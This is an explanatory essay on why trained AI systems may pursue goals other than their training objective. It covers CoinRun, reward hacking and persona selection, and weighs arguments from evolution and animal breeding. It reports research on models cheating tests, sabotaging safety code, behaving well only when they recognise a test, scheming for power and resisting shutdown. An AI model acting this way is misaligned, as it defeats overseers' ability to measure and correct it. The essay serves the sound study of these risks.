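An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the test needs a baseline. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. This difference is too small to suggest partial success, and may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

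A little variety in training makes a large difference to what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then reached coins placed anywhere.

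The original agents may have learned to go right, or they may have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there, which supports the first explanation. However, the agent also had a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

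Training can leave a system pursuing a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another of the team's games, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the team reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

These experiments establish the agents' behavioural objectives, but they don't show that the agents searched for actions that served an inner objective. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation can occur without such a search.

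### Predicting goals from training history

If several goals are consistent with a system's training, the next task is to predict which one it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with agents that walk through mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and others on two in succession, then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects.

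Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, comparing a single score for each object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually affected choices more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

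Brown and Young's model explains these patterns with ten variables, although the network has 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a fixed level. More noticeable features gain more. Suppose the level is 5 and shape gains four times as much as colour:

| Training so far | Cross | Ring | Red |
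| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red, so its features have only 4 left to gain. "Ring" ends up at 3.2 rather than the 4 it would have reached if training had started from scratch. The agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though its most recent training was on rings.

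Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect in these mazes. They used only one kind of network and one random seed per agent.

### Ambiguous training in language models

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was option A. The models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness, including on data outside the training set. Further training without the bias reversed this change, but unevenly.

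Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately created the ambiguity. They trained a small language model on example answers from two characters. Alice answered correctly when a question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

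The team then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on label B instead produced Bob. Training had only changed which character the model expressed, so the model kept its ability to answer.

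A short calculation shows why. Suppose policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. If training adjusts the logarithms of the weights (up to a common constant) by ordinary gradient ascent, each changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. The replicator equation would give the rate rᵢ − r̄, without the extra wᵢ, so two equally rewarded policies would keep the same ratio. Here the more common one grows faster, so a small initial advantage can determine which of them prevails. For example, if two perfect policies have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and a useless one has 0.1, the rates for the first two are 0.06 and 0.03.

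Another experiment used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to later cutoffs, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. None of the planted policies answered those questions, so there was no better policy to select. The result shows how repeated retraining could keep fixing the latest failure without preventing the next one, but it doesn't show how likely this is in a model without planted policies.

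### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that a system trained on reward won't necessarily seek reward. Reward is a signal that the training program uses to change parameters, and it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a CoinRun agent gets a reward after running right, training strengthens the computations that made it run right. The agent's only input is the picture on the screen, and it doesn't have to represent the reward.

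A system can learn to seek reward only if it thinks about reward and those thoughts produce actions that training then strengthens. An agent that never considers tampering with its reward counter never receives reward for tampering, so training can't strengthen that behaviour.

Turner concludes that reward need not become the goal, but he doesn't rule out that it could. His argument is strongest for a system like the CoinRun agent. It is weaker for a large language model, which has read about training, tests and graders and so can reason about them from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning about reward increased during reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a reason to expect more of it, which is that tracking what a grader prefers works on almost any task.

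### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. It treats the patterns of thought inside a model as competitors and asks which of them cause actions that lead training to preserve them. The answer depends on a graph of causes and effects. For a model that learns to write code, a simple version is

pattern of thought → code → tests pass → reward → training strengthens the pattern → influence in deployment → long-term results.

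The code also makes the program work for its user, but this leads to reward only if the tests detect it.

Suppose 90 of 100 training tasks have sound tests. The other ten have faulty tests that reject correct code but accept code written specially to pass them. A pattern that aims at working code earns 90 rewards. These patterns can earn all 100:

- one that aims to pass the tests
- one that aims at reward, or at whatever makes training preserve it (a "fitness-seeker")
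- one that wants lasting power for some other purpose and seeks reward in order to survive training (a "schemer")
- a collection of separate habits, such as writing special code for one kind of test and flattering the user in another kind of task (a "kludge").

Each of these four has a reason to get the reward, or a habit that happens to get it. A system that aims to pass the tests gets reward as a side effect, because passing comes before reward in the graph. A schemer wants lasting power, which comes after reward, so it needs the reward as a means.

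The intended pattern's ten per cent disadvantage can compound quickly. If patterns compete as in the replicator equation, with growth rates of 0.9 for the intended pattern and 1 for a test-passer, the ratio of the test-passer to the intended pattern grows about 148-fold in 50 units of time. Repairing the tests removes the disadvantage but not the other patterns, because all five then earn the same reward.

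Selection by reward doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded patterns prevails. That depends on how common each pattern was at the start, how easily training can strengthen it, and the implicit bias of the training method. Describing training as selection by reward also leaves out changes that don't come from training, such as a system reflecting on its own motives or picking up ideas from other AI systems after release.

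### How quickly a motive can be learned

A toy model of reinforcement learning shows how much the speed of learning can matter. Suppose a language model thinks about the reward in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts succeed with probability A, and the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task, succeed with probability B. The expected reward is

R = pA + (1 − p)B.

Training can raise R by improving either skill or, if A is larger than B, by increasing p. If gradient ascent acts on the log-odds of each quantity, the log-odds of p rise at the rate p(1 − p)(A − B) and those of B rise at the rate (1 − p)B(1 − B).

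Suppose p starts at 1 per cent, A at 80 per cent and B at 40 per cent, with A held fixed for simplicity. Thinking about the reward initially doubles the chance of success, but it is so rare that training seldom strengthens it. The task-specific skill reaches 80 per cent after about eight units of time, when p has risen only to about 1.01 per cent. After that, thinking about the reward no longer raises the chance of success.

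Suppose the model trains on 100 kinds of task, and the habit of thinking about the reward carries over completely from one kind to another, but the task-specific skills don't carry over at all. The habit then grows 100 times as fast, while the skills improve no faster than before. In this case p passes 50 per cent when B is only about 61 per cent. The habit needs about 75 kinds of task to win, or more than 700 if it starts at 0.1 per cent.

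More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the end of the level. Here, more variety makes reward-seeking more likely, because reward is the one thing all the tasks have in common. Adding tasks helps against a proxy when pursuing it earns less reward on some of them, but pursuing reward itself fits what training reinforces on every task.

The toy model assumes that reward-seeking carries over between tasks better than ordinary skill does. This could be wrong, because skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also help with many kinds of task. Nobody has measured the necessary quantities in a large training run, so the figure of 75 is only an illustration.

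### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) puts more weight on pretraining. In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people in it. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question.

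Their main evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more widely. Models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it have expressed a desire to harm people. Models trained to use archaic bird names have said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Training rewarded neither behaviour, but both fit the kind of character who would write the training answers.

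Explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts can prevent a model trained on that code from becoming broadly malicious. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Suppose the model initially gives a 2 per cent probability to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious Assistant would insert a security flaw unasked 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a helpful one. A single example of an unrequested flaw then raises the probability of malice to about 80 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw, either kind of Assistant would probably provide it, so the probability stays near 2 per cent.

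(Treating training as Bayesian updating in this way is a strict version of the idea, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong.)

Research on models' internals also supports the account. When researchers made GPT-4o broadly malicious through narrow training, they found increased activity in a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Increasing or suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than new ones.

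It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. A coin toss was to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a task it preferred or one it dispreferred, and the model had to continue the user's text. In one example, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes similar probabilities.

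Longer reinforcement learning could also weaken the account. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues' impression is that the account didn't become less predictive during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they expect that this could change.

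### Where the predictions differ

These accounts can all be partly right. Turner describes what reward does to a network, the behavioural selection model compares the patterns that reward might strengthen, the toy model adds their speed, and the persona model says which patterns are common at the start. They still lead us to expect different motives, and the motives lead to different behaviour. Take the coding model after it has trained on the faulty tests:

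| Motive | The model sees tests but believes nobody will grade the code | A note says the grader prefers long programs | An unrelated conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working code | Writes correct code | Keeps the program as short as the user needs | Behaves normally |
| Habit of passing tests | Writes special code for the tests | Ignores the note | Behaves normally |
| Reward | Has no reason to pass the tests | Writes a long program | Tries to please any grader it imagines |
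| Lasting power | Does whatever helps it to gain influence later | Writes a long program if this helps it to survive training | Behaves normally unless it sees a chance of gaining power |
| Character of a cheat | May cheat in some other way | Depends on the character | May lie or behave badly |

The predictions are simplified, since a real model may have several of these motives and act on different ones in different settings. But four of the five motives lead to cheating on faulty tests, so we would learn very little about a model's motives by counting how often it cheats there.

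### Evidence of reward hacking

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. In reward hacking, the reward is faulty, and the system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want. The CoinRun agents scored badly in the new levels, whereas a model that cheats on its tests scores well.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight environments that they could exploit. Averaged across models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks increased the rate of exploitation in all but one of the paper's evaluations. This may be because the models practised similar tricks in training, or because they extended a harmless way of reasoning to new cases.

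In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of learning to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments in which these methods worked. One method was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

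Training didn't reward the sabotage, so a narrow habit of passing tests doesn't explain it. The persona model explains it better and also fits the effect of inoculation prompting. When the prompts in training said that cheating was acceptable, the trained model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. But the team had deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so the experiment shows that this can happen, not how often it happens in normal training.

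Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. For example, a model might succeed honestly in 35 per cent of attempts at eight-hour tasks, cheat in 30 per cent and fail in the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 35 per cent and the model's task length is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65 per cent and the length is above eight hours. If the attempts with cheating are discarded, the rate is 50 per cent and the length is eight hours.

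### A procedure for testing

The experiments suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. List the objectives that fit the training record.
2. Build situations in which they predict different actions.
3. Test the system's behaviour there.
4. Examine its internals.
5. Repeat the tests after any further training.

We should draw the list of candidate objectives from the training process. For each rewarded action, we can ask what else was always present when the reward came, as the end of the level was in CoinRun. We should also include reward itself and the characters that the training examples suggest. The main danger is leaving out the true objective. If we had compared only "get the coin" with "go to the wall", moving the coin would have favoured "go to the wall", and we would have been wrong. Some objectives, such as a particular mixture of following instructions and seeking approval, may also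 be hard to describe in words.

A good test situation changes one thing at a time. For example, moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, and making the wall permeable separates the wall from the direction. If a test changes many things at once, the system may fail because it is confused, so the failure is weak evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues addressed this problem in a simple grid world by comparing two explanations of each path, that the system was pursuing some goal or that it was reacting in fixed ways to what was in front of it. The comparison correctly classed an agent that went to the wrong place as pursuing a goal and one that wandered at random as not pursuing one. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

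Behavioural tests also need baselines and many repetitions. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 runs. Misbehaviour that occurs only in rare situations is even harder to detect, because the tests may not include those situations.

Repeating tests doesn't help if the model recognises them. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1 per cent, but the rate in normal use could be 10 per cent. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that the most capable models can tell artificial tests from real use.

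A model's recognition that it is being tested can also hide a trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compares an earlier and a later version of a model from OpenAI's o3 family. The later version had more reinforcement learning and did more "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the test and how it would be scored. It was expected to seek reward more, but none of the visible measures showed this, including how often the models mentioned the grader or did what it preferred. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking did increase and metagaming corrupted the measurements. This is plausible, but the results can't confirm it, because they would look the same if reward-seeking had not increased.

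More realistic tests and comparisons with records of normal use reduce the problem. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. They can search for features linked to deception or to a particular character, then change the activity of those features to see whether the behaviour changes too, since a feature can accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it.

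Examining the wrong part of a network can also mislead. Anyone who looked only at the critic in CoinRun would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The experiment with a permeable wall checked this prediction against the agent's behaviour and showed that it was wrong.

Further training can change what a system pursues, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Training can also make a problem harder to detect. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself. Tests after retraining should include settings that the new training didn't cover. Developers should also keep some of those settings out of all training, because systems with different objectives can all learn to behave well in a test they are trained on.

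## Judging arguments from evolution to AI

Developers can test a model only after training it. Some people think we can predict from human evolution how training will turn out, and their argument is the best-known reason for expecting AI systems to pursue the wrong goals:

1. Natural selection shaped humans for one thing, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, even though many of them now understand it.
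3. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So training a system on an objective will not make it pursue that objective.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes creatures that, unlike humans, care only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their survival or reproduction.

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), writes that optimising apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". Apes ate because they were hungry, and they could not have reasoned about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

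Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement to the chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how the mismatch arises. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to reproduce would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could hold those concepts. An urge to hoard could evolve much more easily. Human tastes arose in the same way, and the supplement calls human desires "brittle proxies of proxies".

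Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. Their example is language models, which training often rewarded for flattering users. The training data was consistent with both an impulse to flatter and a wish to help, but the models seem to have acquired the impulse to flatter.

Human evolution is only one case, so the word "will" in the conclusion depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

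### Why capabilities might generalise further than goals

Soares also expects that AI systems will at some point start working well far outside the conditions of their training, a change he calls the sharp left turn. He predicts that their alignment, meaning their pursuit of what the developers want, will not carry over. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he compares this to the invention of fast food, when better technology turned a small difference between what people liked and what was good for them into a large one.

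Soares's reason is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. If the forager from the earlier section is wrong about where the sweetener is, it goes hungry and can learn from the mistake. If it wants sweetness when selection favoured nutrition, its search succeeds, and it gets no evidence that its goal is wrong. Many kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, while its goal could be almost anything. "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into", he writes.

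Soares adds that greater ability can undo earlier training. Suppose developers train a system in video games until it reliably lets certain characters remove it from the game. He expects this habit to break down once the system can plan well, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve most goals.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* compares this claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes. This makes sense because Soares's asymmetry holds only for a system that learns from the world alone. If people keep scoring the system's choices, they can correct its goals as well as its beliefs, at least where they notice the errors.

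Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the levels, so it is hard to treat progress since 2022 as evidence for or against his argument. He concedes that people who doubt the argument will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

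### Pope's reply about learning within a lifetime

Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns from experience. Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this makes evolution a poor guide to training, where gradient descent directly changes the network that acts.

He thinks that the sudden rise in human abilities has a specific cause. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the gene pool once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. If culture passes on just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than selection could manage. (The comparison treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain update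 is probably worth more.)

AI developers put most of their computation into training the model itself, not into a slow outer search that discards a trained model at every step, so they have no similar waste to eliminate. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

He similarly argues that people who like ice cream have usually learned to like it in the modern environment, by eating it and enjoying it. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern humans are two training runs of similar systems on different data, rather than one trained system that behaved well until it entered a new environment.

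Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he says researchers can study both processes with existing systems. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would seriously damage any of the techniques. He hasn't shown this experimentally, and recommends testing pairs of advances and techniques. He considers self-gathered data riskier than automated research, because a model gets its goals mostly from its data.

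Yudkowsky and Soares accept many of the described differences between the two processes. In another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits of information per generation, and that the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates a slope for each of billions of parameters on every batch.

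However, they think this difference makes matters worse. Selection had room for few separate patterns of behaviour, so it strongly favoured simple solutions, and the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them real friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so it can produce the appearance of friendship without the motive.

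Pope's account of culture is a good reason not to use human history to predict a sudden jump in AI. His point about separate training runs also undermines the ice cream example. Neither argument rules out proxies in AI, since the CoinRun agents learned one under gradient descent with no outer evolution. The reply about friendship would make the outlook worse if it were correct, but it is a conjecture about what gradient descent favours. It also gives up part of the analogy, because its pessimism rests on differences between training and evolution.

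### Whether selection had a target

Another objection is that natural selection did not shape humans for one thing. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a type in a given environment, and the favoured traits change with the environment. For example, making a toxin may help bacteria while their rivals are vulnerable to it, but once the rivals are resistant, the bacteria may do better by saving the energy. On this view, selection gave humans no goal that they could have abandoned.

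In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, says that we could describe selection as having favoured mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. Humans still want to do many of these things, so by that description selection mostly produced what it selected for.

Defenders of the analogy reply that their argument doesn't require selection to have a single target. Fear of death and concern for others are old motives, but they led to the eradication of smallpox only after people understood disease. General motives can produce very different actions when knowledge or technology changes, however many things selection favoured.

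The objection is right about fitness, as earlier sections explained, but changing the description of the target does not remove the practical problem. We could also say that training selected the CoinRun agents for moving right, and that they did move right, but the developers wanted them to get the coin. The objection does weaken the idea that humans have moved catastrophically far from an original goal, because it is hard to say how far they have moved without a single goal to measure from.

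### Human numbers as a measure of success

Some critics accept that fitness is the objective and say that humans have done extremely well by that measure. In the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one side scores a species by its number of gene copies and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. If evolution is a guide to AI, this result would be encouraging.

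The other side replies that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. In the prisoner's dilemma population from the earlier section, for example, defectors took over while the average number of offspring fell. By the relative measure, most people pass up easy opportunities to spread their genes. A third supplement to the book, *A lot of people want kids*, notes that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors.

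Yudkowsky and Soares deny that wanting children, as many people do, amounts to wanting copies of one's genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, prevents all illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, but concede that a few people may care about their genes for the genes' own sake.

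Selection might eventually correct the mismatch. Suppose 1 per cent of people come from families that average three children per couple, everyone else averages 1.5, and children always marry within their group and follow their parents' example. Descendants of the larger families would outnumber everyone else after seven generations. But that takes well over a century, and technology can change faster. A developer might have even less time to correct an AI system that could resist correction.

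Both sides can be right, because the size of the population and the motives of its members are separate matters. For example, the forager's good health on fruit and leaves is not evidence that it wants nutrition.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares treats it as uncontroversial that humans don't maximise fitness, and asks whether an AI that cared about human values alongside other goals would be good enough. He thinks not, because when a powerful system optimises for one of two similar standards, the result can be very different from the best outcome by the other.

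Whether he is right depends partly on diminishing returns. Suppose an AI divides resources between people and some other goal, and gives people 0.9 times the weight of the other goal. The AI gives people nothing if value rises in proportion to resources, but about 45 per cent of the resources if value rises with their square root. Human evolution provides no evidence about which case an AI's values would resemble.

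### Animal breeding as the closer comparison

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection is, because people deliberately shape both. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would plausibly have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expected that if the breeders were careful, the method would keep working far beyond that range before it failed.

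Dogs and livestock support the first part of this. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia expects dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to stay roughly loyal even if they became cleverer than people. The pessimist, Doomimir, answers with breeding experiments that had unintended results. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer.

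A simple model shows what went wrong with the hens. Suppose a coop holds four hens, which lay five eggs each if all are gentle. Each bully lays one extra egg but makes each of the others lay one fewer. In a mixed coop, a bully therefore always lays two more eggs than a gentle hen. A breeder who keeps the best layers ends up with four bullies, and the coop's total falls from 20 eggs to 12. The breeder would keep the gentle hens if he compared the totals of whole coops instead.

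Simplicia concludes that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. The model supports her in that a better way of scoring fixes the problem, but the breeder has to notice the bullying first. A developer who scores a model by users' approval is in a similar position, since both helpfulness and flattery can raise its score.

The breeding evidence has a more serious limit. Bred animals could not understand what their breeders wanted or plan around it, so we can't tell from their loyalty whether a trait would last in an animal that could get what it wanted without its owner.

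Simplicia also argues that training gives people far more control than breeding does. Natural selection provided sparse feedback, which left room for many odd drives, whereas a language model has to match billions of examples. She thinks the simplest function that predicts text is probably just a predictor of text, with no plan to make the text easier to predict. Developers then steer the model with a little reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version.

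Doomimir replies that the resulting model has been optimised to seem good to people, and that ancient humans would also have seemed to be pursuing fitness. He suggests that a good future might require specifying an AI's goals to 100 bits of precision, or about one possibility in 10³⁰. Simplicia suspects that the target is much larger and that a good approximation would preserve most of the value. The dialogue leaves this disagreement open, and nothing in the history of evolution or breeding could settle it.

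### A checklist for comparisons

One way to judge an analogy is to test its other predictions. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* suggests, for example, that attackers usually win the contest to fool neural networks, just as arms races are common in evolution. Matches like this suggest that the two processes have something in common, but they don't show that the shared features are the ones that determine a system's goals, so it is better to compare those features directly.

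| Question | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the process select or change? | Genes, which build brains that learn | Genes, through the choice of parents | Every parameter of the network | The parameters of a pretrained network, in language models |
| Is the objective fixed? | No, and nobody wrote one | The breeder sets it and can change it, but survival also counts | Yes, to predict the data | Usually within a run, though developers can change the reward |
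| How much feedback does each update carry? | A handful of bits per generation | A few bits for each choice of parents | A right answer for every word or part of a word | Often one score for a long attempt |
| Could the product represent the objective? | Not for nearly all of history | No | Increasingly, as training goes on | Yes, for a capable language model |
| Can anyone inspect and correct it midway? | No | Yes, by watching the animals | Yes, by testing, looking inside and changing the data | Yes, unless the model hides the problem |

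None of these differences undermines the modest conclusion that a system need not pursue the objective it was trained on. Experiments on trained networks support that conclusion directly, so it no longer depends on the evolutionary argument. The stronger conclusions depend on particular rows of the table.

Whether to predict a sudden jump in ability depends on what the process changes. If Pope is right about culture, humans improved suddenly because they began passing on what they learned instead of losing it when they died, and ordinary training has no such bottleneck to remove. An AI system that kept learning after release and passed the results to its successors would be more like the human case.

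A fixed, written objective makes it easier to say what training rewarded and removes the dispute about what fitness is. But the developers may still have chosen the wrong objective, just as the hen breeder's rule was clear but poorly chosen.

Pretraining usually gives a model much more feedback than reinforcement learning does. A breeder who keeps the best of eight animals gets at most three bits from the choice. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, while a text of 1,000 words gives a model at least 1,000 right answers. Some reinforcement learning methods give more feedback by scoring individual steps. Simplicia's argument about dense feedback is therefore much stronger for pretraining. Her remark about a little reinforcement learning also fits older models better, since developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025. Even dense feedback helps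 only if it distinguishes between the possible goals, which feedback on the original CoinRun levels did not.

Human ancestors couldn't represent inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't connect that concept to their motives, and humans came to pursue proxies for it instead. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model that already understands its developers' instructions when reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a squirrel, such a model can be aimed at the intended goal itself. But it can also represent the grader and the reward, so it may understand the intended goal and still pursue something else. Soares similarly says that correct answers to moral questions are little evidence of alignment.

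The clearest advantage developers have over natural selection is that they can correct the process midway, and Soares acknowledges that people who foresee a problem can adjust their training. But this doesn't answer his worry about failures that appear only after a system is capable enough to resist or evade correction. We can't infer from evolution how common those failures will be, because nobody was trying to correct evolution.

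### Selection between AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, separately argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems as a population, because companies and users copy some systems and abandon others. This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside training. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success.

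Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when organisms are related or return each other's favours. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to apply between humans and much more capable AI systems, so he expects competition to favour AI systems that seek power and preserve themselves.

This argument from evolution is a reply to the reassurance, which *The Selfish Machine* quotes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that AI systems will lack human vices because they did not evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the longer academic version, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. A process can meet these minimum conditions and still differ from evolution in the wild in most other ways.

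They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places processes along several scales from typical to marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. AI development is towards the marginal end of several of these scales. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so AI systems don't inherit only from their predecessors. Engineers can redesign a system in one large step. Most importantly, they choose changes with some idea of the effects, whereas mutations occur regardless of their effects.

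Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and against aggression. They also compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and conclude that ruthless market competition need not have the same results as blind selection.

Their argument depends on whether the people choosing can see the traits that matter. The hens became aggressive under human selection because the breeder considered only egg production. Suppose AI systems that ignore restrictions do 5 per cent more work, and firms copy systems in proportion to the work they do. After 50 rounds of copying, the ratio of rule-breaking to rule-abiding systems has grown about 11-fold, although no firm wanted rule-breakers. If firms find and remove more than about 4.8 per cent of the rule-breakers in each round, the ratio falls instead. Fairly weak oversight can therefore reverse the trend in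 this example, but only if rule-breaking is visible.

*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* argues that developers can't escape selection by using a better algorithm, since whichever code becomes more common has been selected for. This is true in the same broad sense as the Price equation, which holds for any population. We can't tell from this whether obedient or selfish systems will become more common, because that depends on what people copy and why.

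Another reason to expect AI systems to preserve themselves and gain resources is that doing so helps with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich also leave this reason aside. Soares's argument about shutdown relies on it, so their criticism of Hendrycks does not answer Soares's argument.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They expect that if highly capable AI systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection will favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Nobody would then be removing the rule-breakers in the example, and any trait that helped a system make more copies of itself would spread.
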